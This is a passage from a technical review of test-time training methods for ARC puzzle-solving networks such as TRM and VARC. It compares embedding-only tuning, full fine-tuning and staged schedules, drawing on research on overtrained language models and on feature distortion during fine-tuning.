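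The number of variants in pre-training made a clearer difference. VARC scored 3.0 to 7.6 points lower with 1,001 variants than with 51 in all eight comparisons, while TRM changed by between −1.8 and +2.9 points. Too few presentations of each variant may have contributed to VARC's lower scores but can't fully explain them. At 40 million presentations, each pair was presented only 31 times per variant with 1,001 variants, compared with 602 times with 51. Increasing the total to 130 million raised the 31 to 100, but VARC still did no better on the whole.

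VARC may also have overfitted, which means learning details of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones. Its 130 million training presentations covered 51 variants of each pair, so the network trained on each variant almost 2,000 times. Hu and colleagues found signs of overfitting in a 66-million-parameter version of VARC, which fitted the training data better than the 18-million-parameter version but scored 53.0% on the test, 1.5 points lower.

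### Language models that train for too long

Very long pre-training can also make language models harder to fine-tune, even though they usually pre-train on so much text that they repeat little of it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions, starting from versions saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. The researchers did not find this effect in the larger OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

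They attribute the decline to models' growing sensitivity to parameter changes. The longer a model had trained, the more a change of a given size reduced its performance, even when the change came from random noise instead of fine-tuning.

A simplified two-layer network shows how this can come about. It learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose the next feature has strength σ, the layers have width d, and noise of size γ then disturbs every parameter. Learning the feature changes the loss after the disturbance by at least

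2dγ²σ − σ²

The term σ² is the feature's contribution to accuracy, and 2dγ²σ is the extra damage that noise can now do. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in pre-training, only weak features are left to learn, so learning each one may raise the loss.

In reply, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to the learning rate rather than the amount of text. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which they argue moves the model into a region where the loss has higher curvature. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, training became unstable once the curvature exceeded 2/η, where η is the step size. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that limit from 20 to 200, so the model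 can settle where the curvature is too high for the larger steps of fine-tuning.

Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training. An estimate of the model's curvature stayed flat during that time and jumped when the learning rate began to fall. The amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove the cause.

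Springer and colleagues had already tried to rule out the learning rate. In a second set of experiments, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and reduced the rate to zero in every run. Longer training still made the models more sensitive. This is evidence that the final learning rate is not the whole cause, but the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the effects of longer training and a low learning rate remain hard to separate.

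Other work also suggests that the best model before fine-tuning may not be the best afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had stayed constant during pre-training, although reducing it could give better results before fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during pre-training, led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning problems at each of three learning rates.

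Much of this research measures forgetting, which matters less in test-time training. VARC's program discards the adapted weights after each puzzle, so forgetting how to solve other puzzles does no harm unless the network also loses general skills it needs for the new input. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, very long pre-training eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself in two of six cases. In the other four, any damage was to the model's earlier abilities.

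Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied how much a second stage of training still improves a model. After more than 450 training runs, they found that this formula fitted the final loss well:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage lowers the loss at the start of the second stage but makes it fall more slowly during that stage. When the terms containing D₁ are collected, the exponent of D₁ is −α₁ + α₃ log D₂. More pre-training therefore lowers the loss as long as log D₂ is below α₁/α₃, and raises it when log D₂ is above that value.

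The harmful range is only a prediction. Liew and Kato looked for it by training a small model for an extremely long second stage, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. In a related experiment, training from scratch did overtake reuse. They built a billion-parameter model by copying the layers of a model half its size, and it started ahead of a randomly initialized model of the same size but eventually fell behind.

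Adaptation to an ARC task is at the opposite extreme, with at most 300,300 presentations after 40 million or more in pre-training. If the formula applied to ARC, longer pre-training would probably still help, as it did for TRM. VARC's losses may come more from repeating the same few puzzles.

### Variants and votes at the test

Increasing the number of variants at test time from 51 to 1,001 improved TRM's score in nine of ten comparisons, with a median gain of 0.8 points, but improved VARC's in only three of ten, with a median loss of 0.4 points. TRM gained most without pre-training at the larger budget, where its score rose from 10.37% to 19.63%.

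When presentations are scarce, only a pre-trained network seems to benefit from extra variants. At 15,300 presentations, every pre-trained version of both networks had the right grid among its candidates more often when the number of variants was increased to 1,001. For VARC, this rate rose from 43.00% to 47.63% with the lightest pre-training but fell from 34.75% to 23.13% without pre-training.

Roye-Azar and colleagues saw a related pattern very early in TRM's training. They trained one model on the original tasks and another on 1,000 variants of each, both for 2,500 steps, about 0.3% of the usual length. The first model solved 0.38% of the evaluation tasks, whether it had one attempt or 1,000. The second solved none with one attempt and 1.63% with 1,000. These percentages amount to only a few tasks, but they suggest that training on variants first widens the range of a model's answers and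 later improves its top answer.

Voting improves the top answer considerably once the network is trained. The fully trained TRM that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested solved 29.25% of tasks with a single answer to the original input and 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 variants. For VARC, Hu and colleagues report 35.9% from a single view and 49.8% from a vote over 510 views. Allowing a second answer raised this to 54.5%. They suggest that voting helps so much because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

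HRM performed nearly as well with 300 variants as with 1,000. ARC Prize could test votes over fewer variants than HRM was trained on, but not over more, because the network can handle only variants from its training.

A fair comparison of two initialisations therefore has to use the same voting procedure for both. A pre-trained network that votes over 1,000 variants could score more than 10 points higher than a randomly initialised one that gives a single answer, even if pre-training contributed nothing.

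### Sampling instead of adapting

Computing time at test can also be used to generate more answers instead of training the network. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, argues that when time is short, this is usually the better choice for language models that solve puzzles by writing programs. The model writes many programs for each puzzle, and those that do best when run on the demonstration pairs determine the answer to the new input.

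To train at test time, a model that writes programs needs correct ones to train on, and it first has to find them by sampling. TRM and VARC don't have this problem. Once the model has found a correct program for a puzzle, the computer can run it on the new input, so training the model to write that program more often adds nothing for that puzzle. According to Trelis, such training makes the first program right more often but hardly raises the chance that at least one of 1,000 is right.

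Trelis illustrates this with published results for SOAR, a method that alternates between sampling programs and fine-tuning on them. One round of fine-tuning raised a large model's score from 26% to about 41%, with 32 samples per puzzle before and after. But the fine-tuning data came from about 6,000 further attempts, and the gain looks much smaller if the untuned model can use a similar number of samples to answer.

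The argument is sound where correct programs are rare, but Trelis did not compare the two uses at equal computing time. Its entry solved two of the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks (1.67%), too few to tell which strategy works better. Even after extensive sampling from stronger models, the team had correct programs for only eight of the 120 public evaluation tasks, so it had little to train on. Fine-tuning could still help if learning from solved tasks enabled the model to solve others.

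TRM and VARC use the demonstration pairs as training data, so adaptation can begin at once. Sampling more answers from TRM cannot replace adaptation, because TRM treats all new tasks alike until it adapts, and the extra answers would not reveal which rule applies.

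## Updating only the task embedding

The smallest change that could teach TRM or VARC a new task is to train only the task's embedding and freeze the trunk. McGovern tried this with TRM and scored close to zero, while Deliège and colleagues tried it with VARC and solved about one task in six.

### The procedure

The program loads the pre-trained network, freezes the trunk and creates a new embedding e. It then runs the demonstration pairs through the network and changes only e:

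e ← e − η ∇ₑ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ, e; θ₀), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output grids of pair i, f is the network, L is the loss and θ₀ stands for the trunk's pre-trained parameters, which stay fixed.

Freezing the trunk saves only about a third of the computation in each training step. The embedding enters at the first layer, so the program still has to carry the gradient back from the output through every layer. Ordinary training does two calculations per layer on the way back, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights, and each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. Embedding-only tuning skips the calculation for the weights. The saving in storage is much larger, since the embedding's 512 numbers take up 2 kilobytes and VARC's 18 million parameters take up 72 megabytes.

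McGovern used the method to test the strict form of feature reuse. If training the embedding alone solved unseen tasks, this would suggest that the trunk already has the necessary operations and the embedding only selects them. Failure is harder to interpret, because the trunk may lack an operation, the optimiser may miss a vector that would work, or it may find one that fits the demonstration pairs but gives the wrong answer for the new input.

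In full fine-tuning, the trunk learns from all the variants of a task together. When the trunk is frozen, the variants share no trainable parameters, because each has its own embedding. Each embedding therefore has to capture the rule from its own variant's roughly three pairs, and the other variants help only in the vote.

### Starting values and learning rates

McGovern had hoped that starting TRM's task embedding at random values, with the same mean and variance as the pre-trained embeddings, would reduce overfitting, but this did worse than starting at their average. Distance may be part of the reason. A random start is about 41% farther from the pre-trained embeddings than their average is, measured by root-mean-square distance. The extra distance matters only if good embeddings for new tasks resemble the pre-trained ones.

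The embeddings' higher learning rate, 0.02 compared with 0.0002 for the trunk, makes up for how rarely each embedding is updated. McGovern's simulation on public tasks ran 6,000 steps of 384 examples each, spread over 120 tasks with 1,001 versions per task, so each embedding came up about 19 times. If every update moves each number in the embedding by about the learning rate, 19 updates move it by at most 0.4. At the trunk's rate, they would move it by less than 0.004.

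According to Hu and colleagues, VARC's standard test-time training uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for all parameters. This could help explain why new embeddings often stay close to their random starting values in full fine-tuning. Millions of trunk parameters share the embedding's learning rate, and together they may fit the pairs before the embedding has moved far.

### Two conflicting results

In McGovern's simulation, which adapted an ARC-AGI-1 network to 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, tuning only the task embedding scored near zero, well below full fine-tuning.

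Deliège and colleagues started from the VARC network that Hu and colleagues had trained on ARC-AGI-1. They tested it on the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, on ConceptARC and on Mini-ARC, a set of ARC-like tasks with grids of 5 by 5 cells. They call embedding-only tuning Embed-TTT. These are the shares of tasks solved, in per cent:

| Test tasks | Embedding only, pass@1 | Embedding only, pass@2 | Full fine-tuning, pass@1 | Full fine-tuning, pass@2 |
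|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 13.0 | 17.2 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| ConceptARC | 8.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| Mini-ARC | 22.2 | 34.9 | 59.7 | 62.4 |

At pass@2, training only the task embedding reached 32% of the full fine-tuning score on ARC-AGI-1, 44% on ConceptARC and 56% on Mini-ARC. The ConceptARC scores are low partly because each task has three test inputs and the network has to get all of them right. With embedding-only training, it solved 33.3% of the individual ConceptARC test inputs.

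Deliège and colleagues say they train less than 0.01% of the network. One embedding has 512 of the network's 18 million parameters, or 0.003%. But VARC usually uses 51 versions of a task, each with its own embedding, so the program trains 26,112 parameters per task. That is about 0.15% of the network, still a small share.

Deliège and colleagues also trained up to eight embeddings per task and kept the one with the lowest training loss, which raised pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1 from 17.2% to 18.5%, or about five more tasks. The small gain suggests that unlucky starting values are not the main obstacle, although the embedding with the lowest training loss need not be the one that works on the new input. Training two embeddings that the network applies one after the other did better, reaching up to 20.3%. They expect little from taking either approach further, given the computation required.

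### What could explain the gap

Much of the gap could come from task difficulty. McGovern's best competition score on ARC-AGI-2, after training the whole network, was 6.67%. If embedding-only tuning reached 32% of the whole-network score, as it did for VARC on ARC-AGI-1, it would score 2.1%, or two to three tasks out of 120. At that success rate, it would solve at most one task about 27% of the time. The two results, 17.2% and "near zero", may therefore conflict much less than they appear to.

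Difficulty may not be the full explanation, though. Six of McGovern's 120 tasks also appear in ARC-AGI-1, so the trunk had already trained on them. For any of the six that TRM had learned to solve, a working embedding must exist, and a good search should find it again. This suggests a problem with the search as well as with the trunk, but the evidence is weak because TRM may have learned only one or two of the six.

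TRM's embeddings received little training. At test time, an embedding receives about 300 presentations on VARC's standard schedule, 100 for each of three pairs, compared with about 19 in McGovern's simulation. The difference in pre-training is even larger, because TRM spreads its training over a separate embedding for every variant. If two variants of the same puzzle can have unrelated embeddings, as McGovern's cosine similarities suggest, a small change to an embedding may not produce a similar rule, and the gradient is then of little use for finding a better one.

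TRM's trunk depends completely on the embedding, as Roye-Azar and colleagues found, while VARC's trunk can largely ignore the embedding if the trunk is free to adapt. This does not necessarily make TRM better suited to this method, because a network can depend on its embeddings and still be hard to control with a new one. If TRM works like a hash map, as Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest, an embedding that is nearly right may be no more useful than a wrong one.

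The extra RE-ARC pairs may also have helped VARC. With three pairs per task, a network can fit its training data by memorising outputs, and McGovern reports that TRM heavily overfitted. With 1,000 pairs per task, it is easier to fit them by learning the rule, which favours a trunk that executes rules and an embedding that specifies them. Hu and colleagues varied the number of extra pairs per task in pre-training and then fine-tuned the whole network:

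| Extra RE-ARC pairs per task | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1 (%) | 31.5 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 54.0 |

The effect on embedding-only tuning could be larger, because a frozen trunk cannot make up for poor pre-training.

The two studies also differ in that McGovern's program adapts to all tasks together, while VARC's adapts to each one separately. In full fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues scored about 10 points higher with separate training. They suspect that joint training makes the network forget what it learned in pre-training. Updating only the task embeddings leaves the trunk unchanged, and different tasks share no trainable parameters. Training them jointly or separately should therefore make almost no difference, as long as each embedding gets the same number of presentations.

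A direct comparison would take fairly little compute. Repeating the adaptation runs of Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck from the same pre-trained networks, but with the trunk frozen, would remove the differences in data and task difficulty. If TRM still scored near zero and VARC did not, the cause would have to be the networks themselves or how they use embeddings.

### What the trained embeddings contain

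An embedding can contain useful information about a rule even if the network fails to solve the task. To look for such information, Deliège and colleagues presented VARC's 400 training tasks as if they were new. They trained a new embedding for each task and checked whether the original was among the five embeddings closest to the new one by cosine similarity. It was for 86.25% of tasks when they tuned only the embedding, and for 6.5% when they used full fine-tuning. Chance would give 1.3%.

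This shows that the optimiser can find a suitable vector again when one exists. It is weaker evidence that the network infers rules, because the trunk had already trained on the same tasks and, as Deliège and colleagues point out, memorisation might be enough. The original embedding was easier to recover for tasks that the network solved (91.2%) than for those it failed (77.1%). The same test on TRM would help show whether the search causes its near-zero score.

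Full fine-tuning sometimes keeps this information. On a VARC network trained on ConceptARC, it recovered the original embedding for 69.4% of tasks, compared with 98.8% for embedding-only tuning.

Deliège and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property of a task, such as its rule, from a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. If a probe works on tasks it was not fitted to, the embeddings contain that property in an easily readable form. ConceptARC sorts its tasks into 16 concepts, so they fitted a probe on eight tasks per concept and tested it on the other two. The probe identified the right concept for 60.6% of tasks after embedding-only tuning and 21.3% after full fine-tuning, compared with 6.2% by chance.

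For a cleaner test, they built a dataset with 15 known rules, each made of up to two simple operations such as moving or enlarging a coloured cell. They trained a network and a probe on one task per rule, then tested the probe on 150 new tasks that followed the same rules. The probe identified the correct rule for all the new tasks after embedding-only tuning, but for only 11.3% of them after full fine-tuning. Random guessing would get 6.7%.

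Part of that difference arises because the probe was fitted to the original training embeddings, and full fine-tuning puts new embeddings in a different region of the space. Fitting the probe to embeddings that had gone through the same test-time procedure raised its accuracy after full fine-tuning to 39.2%. Full fine-tuning therefore leaves some information about the rule in the embedding, though much less than embedding-only tuning does.

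The evidence is less clear for unseen rules. Deliège and colleagues matched each ARC-AGI-1 task to the ConceptARC task with the closest embedding, then checked the matched task's concept against their own labels. The concept was correct for 36.3% of 80 evaluation tasks, and for 60% of the quarter with the closest matches. They give chance as about 6.3%, but each task could have up to three correct labels, so random guessing could have been right up to 19% of the time.

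For most evaluation tasks, distance from the nearest training task also predicted little about whether VARC would solve them. The exceptions were the closest tenth, where VARC tended to succeed or fail as it did on the nearest training task, and very distant tasks, which it often failed to solve.

### Searching from a better starting point

Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, describe a network that starts its search from a guess based on the demonstration pairs, instead of an average or random vector. Their Latent Program Network has an encoder, which turns each demonstration pair into a vector of 256 numbers, and a decoder, which takes a vector and an input grid and produces an output grid. The program averages the vectors of all the pairs to get a first guess z. It then freezes the decoder and improves the guess:

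z ← z + α ∇_z Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here p is the probability the decoder gives to the correct output, and α is the step size. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, so this procedure differs from embedding-only tuning only in its starting point.

Training also prepares the network for the search. To predict the output of one pair, the network computes z from only the vectors of the other pairs, so the encoder cannot copy the answer into z. Training can also include a gradient step on z before computing the training loss.

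Macfarlane and Bonnet measured the benefit of including gradient steps on z in training, using a simple task that involves pasting a hidden pattern at a marked position. A network trained without these steps improved from 3.2% to 67.5% after 100 search steps at test time, though the results varied a lot between runs. A network trained with one gradient step improved from 8.6% to 99.5%. TRM's and VARC's pre-training doesn't include separate steps on the embedding, since the trunk and the embeddings always train together. Adding such steps might make their embeddings easier to search.

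For ARC, they trained a 178-million-parameter version on RE-ARC data and compared it with a network that reads the demonstration pairs directly and updates its weights at test time. The table gives pass@2 in per cent for different amounts of test-time computation. "Known rules" are original ARC training puzzles, whose rules RE-ARC covers, and "new rules" are the evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Arithmetic operations | Known rules, vector search | Known rules, weight updates | New rules, vector search | New rules, weight updates |
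|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 68.75 | 45.75 | 7.75 | 5.85 |
| 2 × 10¹² | 75.95 | 51.75 | 10.25 | 7.35 |
| 2 × 10¹³ | 80.00 | 58.50 | 15.25 | 13.50 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 76.25 | 58.75 | 15.50 | 16.00 |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 78.50 | 57.00 | 15.50 | 15.25 |

On new rules, the search doubled the score and then stopped improving at 15.5%. This is close to the 17.2% that VARC reached by updating only its embeddings, although the two networks have very different designs. Both were trained on RE-ARC, which covers only the 400 training rules. That may limit how many new rules either network can express, and Macfarlane and Bonnet also blame the narrow range of rules in their training data.

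Prompt tuning is a close counterpart to embedding-only tuning for language models. It trains vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) start these vectors from the model's own representation of the demonstration pairs instead of random or unrelated words. That representation already contains the answers, so when training on one pair, the method hides the part that comes from that pair. Across several benchmarks, including ARC, the method did better than ordinary prompt tuning and in-context learning, and came close to test-time training of the weights while using less computation.

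Initializing the task embedding from the example pairs does not make up for a trunk that lacks the skills the task requires. Lu and colleagues used a billion-parameter language model for ARC. As released, the model solved none of the 400 evaluation tasks, so they first had to fine-tune it on the ARC training tasks.

### Combining old operations and adding new ones

McGovern compares TRM's adaptation with latent program search and argues that searching over vectors can find the best combination of operations the network already has but cannot add new ones. McGovern suggests this limit as one of three reasons for TRM's better performance after full fine-tuning, along with TRM's wider range of task variants and its recursion.

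The large gap between known and new rules in Macfarlane and Bonnet's results fits this argument. However, their other network did no better on new rules even though its weights were updated, scoring at most 16.0%. VARC supports McGovern more directly, because the same pre-trained network solved three times as many tasks when its trunk was also updated.

Updating only the task embedding is probably limited more by where the trained parameters act than by how few there are. Aghajanyan and colleagues adapted a language model to a new task by training only about 200 parameters, but those parameters changed weights throughout the network. A task embedding has more than twice as many, but the frozen trunk determines how they can affect the output.

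McGovern's argument may even be too generous to vector search, which often fails to combine operations that the network already knows. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, tested this on sequences of 20 items. In one test, the networks trained on shifts of one to five places and then had to shift by six to ten. In another, they trained on shifts of seven to nine places and had to shift by one to three. In the last, they trained on single operations and had to apply two in a row. All the methods were at least 95% accurate on the kinds of task they had trained on. On the new ones, their accuracy in per cent was:

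| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Two operations in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Search over one vector | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| Search over a sequence of tokens | 99 | 100 | 91 |

The last method, the Neural Language Interpreter, replaces the single vector with a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary that the network learns. The decoder executes the tokens in order, applying each to the result of the previous one. In the first test, one token came to mean "shift by one" and another "shift by two". To shift by eight, the search found a sequence with four "shift by one" tokens and two "shift by two" tokens. Without the search, this network did no better than the others.

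These tasks are far simpler than ARC puzzles, and Macfarlane and colleagues did not test the method on ARC. On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that process lists of numbers, the single-vector network was better at some kinds of generalisation, such as applying familiar concepts in a new order.

Still, the results suggest why a frozen trunk may fail even when the embedding is informative. Deliège and colleagues saw this when they combined moving a cell with recolouring it. The trained embeddings lay close to those of both component rules, but the frozen trunk solved none of the combined tasks. TRM works in repeated steps but receives the same embedding at every step, so it has no separate instruction for each. VARC improved from 17.2% to 20.3% with two embeddings in sequence, which may be a small sign that separate instructions help on ARC too.

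## Updating the whole network, at once or in stages

A frozen trunk can fail a task even when the embedding describes the rule well, so TRM and VARC normally train the trunk too. Full fine-tuning trains the trunk from the first step, when the new embedding contains no information about the task. The loss is initially high, largely because the embedding is wrong, but the trunk's gradient gives the change that would improve the output for that embedding. The first updates can therefore alter a good trunk to suit a bad embedding that will soon change.

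The problem is easiest to see in TRM, where every variant of every new task starts from the same average embedding. Suppose a batch contains the gravity puzzle and its quarter-turn variant. Coloured cells must fall in the first and slide left in the second, but both have the same embedding. Unless the grids reveal the variant, the trunk can only move towards a compromise between the two rules. McGovern describes the new embeddings as "out of sync" with the trunk, and tried training them alone for a while before updating the trunk.

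### The two procedures

Below, θ stands for the trunk's parameters, e for the new task embeddings, L for the loss on a batch of demonstration pairs, and η₁ and η₂ for the two learning rates.

Full fine-tuning:

1. Load the pre-trained θ and create e.
2. On every batch, update both: θ ← θ − η₁∇_θ L and e ← e − η₂∇_e L.
3. Stop when the budget runs out, then answer the new input.

Staged schedule:

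1. Load the pre-trained θ and create e.
2. Freeze θ and update only the embeddings: e ← e − η₂∇_e L.
3. After a set number of steps, unfreeze θ and continue training.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, then answer the new input.

The schedules for TRM and VARC differ in step 3, where McGovern's program for TRM updates θ and e together, while the VARC program of Deliège and colleagues updates only θ.

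VARC's ordinary full fine-tuning already includes a milder safeguard, warm-up. In Hu and colleagues' settings, the learning rate rises gradually during the first 10 of 100 passes through the data. With three pairs, 51 variants and batches of eight, that is about 190 of 1,900 steps. Warm-up keeps the first trunk updates small, but it also slows the embedding, so it doesn't let the embedding adapt before the trunk.

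### Staging in TRM

McGovern compared the schedules in the simulation on public tasks, adapting an ARC-AGI-1 network to ARC-AGI-2 for 6,000 steps. One run trained the whole network throughout, and two others kept the trunk frozen for the first quarter or the first half of the steps. These three runs improved the most, far more than embedding-only tuning, and none was clearly better than the others. McGovern warns that the results are noisy, and with 120 tasks a single extra solution changes the score by 0.83 points.

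The runs tied even though the trunk received 6,000 updates in one and only 3,000 in another. Apparently, either the trunk's early updates contribute little or the embeddings' head start makes up for their absence. Staging also saves some computation. A step with a frozen trunk takes about a third less computation, so the quarter schedule should save roughly 8% and the half schedule roughly 17%.

However, the comparison barely tests whether it helps to give the trunk a good embedding first. The trunk stays fixed for only the first quarter of the 6,000 steps. Those 1,500 steps include 576,000 presentations spread over 120,120 embeddings, or about five per embedding. At a learning rate of 0.02, five updates move each of an embedding's values by about 0.1 at most, so many embeddings may still contain very little information about their tasks when the trunk starts to change.

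McGovern attributes the competition entry's 6.67% score to full fine-tuning in the abstract, but states in the methods section that the submissions trained only the embeddings for the first quarter of the epochs. The two statements are compatible, since every parameter trains during the other three quarters, and the abstract contrasts full fine-tuning with training only the embeddings or low-rank adapters. But the score comes from a staged schedule, so it is not evidence for training everything from the first step.

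### Staging in VARC

For VARC, Deliège and colleagues first trained the embedding, then froze it and trained the trunk. They used the same pre-trained network and test sets as for embedding-only tuning. Training in stages gave better results on all three sets, and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later described the gains as "moderate yet consistent".

Whether the gains are real depends on how much VARC's score varies between runs. The standard deviation of 0.7 points that Hu and colleagues measured on ARC-AGI-1 means about 1.0 point for the difference between two single runs. Nobody has published the equivalent for ConceptARC or Mini-ARC. If a task there is about as likely to change between solved and unsolved, the noise in points grows with √(400/n), where n is the number of tasks. That gives the following comparison at pass@2:

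| Test set | Tasks | Full fine-tuning (%) | Staged (%) | Gap (points) | Noise in the gap (points) | Gap ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ConceptARC | 160 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Mini-ARC | 149 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The gap on ARC-AGI-1 is only about six tasks. Hu and colleagues averaged 54.5% with full fine-tuning. One of the two scores in the table is a standard deviation below that average, and the other is a standard deviation above it. Two runs of the same method could easily differ this much.

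On ConceptARC, staging solved eight more tasks, which is probably a real improvement. The noise estimate may be too low, because each task depends on three test inputs. If the noise were twice as large, the gap would be only 1.6 standard deviations. But staging also did better when Deliège and colleagues scored each test input separately (57.1% compared with 53.8%).

The 13-task gap on Mini-ARC would still be fairly convincing if the noise were twice as large, but its size is uncertain. The gap shrinks to six tasks (63.8% compared with 59.7%) when one answer is allowed instead of two.

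Part of the improvement could come from extra training. If both stages have VARC's usual length, staging takes about two thirds more computation than full fine-tuning. In the budget study by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, multiplying the number of presentations by 20 raised the pre-trained VARC's score by roughly 3 to 7 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, two thirds more training would add about half a point to one point. That could explain much of the gap on ARC-AGI-1, but not the gap on Mini-ARC. Deliège and colleagues acknowledge that staging is slower and improves scores only slightly. A fairer test would train the whole network for as long as the two stages take together.

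### Where the rule ends up

A rough count shows why VARC's new embedding often stays close to its random start when the whole network trains at once. With Adam, VARC's optimiser, one step lowers the loss by roughly

η Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i. For any one variant, this sum includes 512 numbers from the embedding and 18 million from the trunk, about 35,000 times as many. Unless the embedding's gradients are thousands of times larger, nearly all of the improvement comes from the trunk, which fits the pairs before the embedding has moved far.

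In TRM, the trunk is smaller and the embeddings have a learning rate 100 times higher. By the same count, the trunk's advantage is only about 140 to one, so the embeddings should account for more of the adaptation.

Deliège and colleagues report that VARC loses little if its embedding stays frozen at random values or at zero, but their experiments were preliminary and they give no figures. The result for zero is surprising because the variants of a task can follow different rules, and without a label the trunk would have to infer from the grid alone whether the coloured cells should fall or slide left. This problem does not arise for rules that stay the same under rotation, and for other rules the colours or the layout may often be enough to tell the variants apart.

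Deliège and colleagues' tasks that combine moving a cell with recolouring it show more directly that the rule ends up in the trunk. Tuning only the embedding, with the trunk frozen, solved none of these tasks, while full fine-tuning produced the right output about 99.95% of the time. But the embeddings from full fine-tuning were almost useless for identifying the rule. Their ten closest neighbours among the 57 training embeddings never included both component rules, whereas after embedding-only tuning they always did.

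Full fine-tuning also disturbs how embeddings relate to one another. Deliège and colleagues presented VARC's training tasks as new ones and compared each new embedding's ten nearest neighbours with those of the original. On average, 33% matched after embedding-only tuning and 4% after full fine-tuning, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

Replacing TRM's embeddings with a blank one cut its score to zero, seemingly the opposite of VARC's result, but the two tests differed. TRM's embeddings were replaced after training, so its trunk, unlike VARC's, could not adapt to the blank one. Roye-Azar and colleagues caution that their result applies to one trained model and does not rule out training a TRM that depends less on its embeddings. A closer comparison would give each new TRM embedding fixed random values and train only the trunk. Freezing the embeddings at TRM's usual starting point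 would not work, because the new tasks share one trunk and would all have the same embedding.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Training the new part first has a precedent in image classification. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied networks that keep their pre-trained layers and get a new output layer, called a head. The head starts with random values or zeros, so if the whole network is trained at once, the pre-trained layers begin adapting to a head that is still wrong.

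Their argument uses a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B computes the features and v is the head. For one training example with input x and correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

∇_B L = −2(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0 for every training input x, so the gradient does not change Bu, the features for that direction. Training therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. The head adjusts to these changed features, but it is also applied to the unchanged ones when a new input points in another direction.

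An invented example with two inputs makes this concrete. Let the network compute v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so only the head v still has to reach 1. The single training example is x = (1, 0), with the answer 1. Because x₂ is zero, b₂ never changes. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant during training, which determines where v and b₁ end up:

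| Initial head v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0), correct 1 | Output for (0, 1), correct 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from training the head first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the training example perfectly. In the top two rows, b₁ changed to compensate for part of the head's error, so the network gives a wrong answer for an input it has not trained on. When the head trains first, it reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so b₁ does not change.

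Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differed from the training images. In one, a network trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Images like the training images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
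| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Staging also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the different images to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

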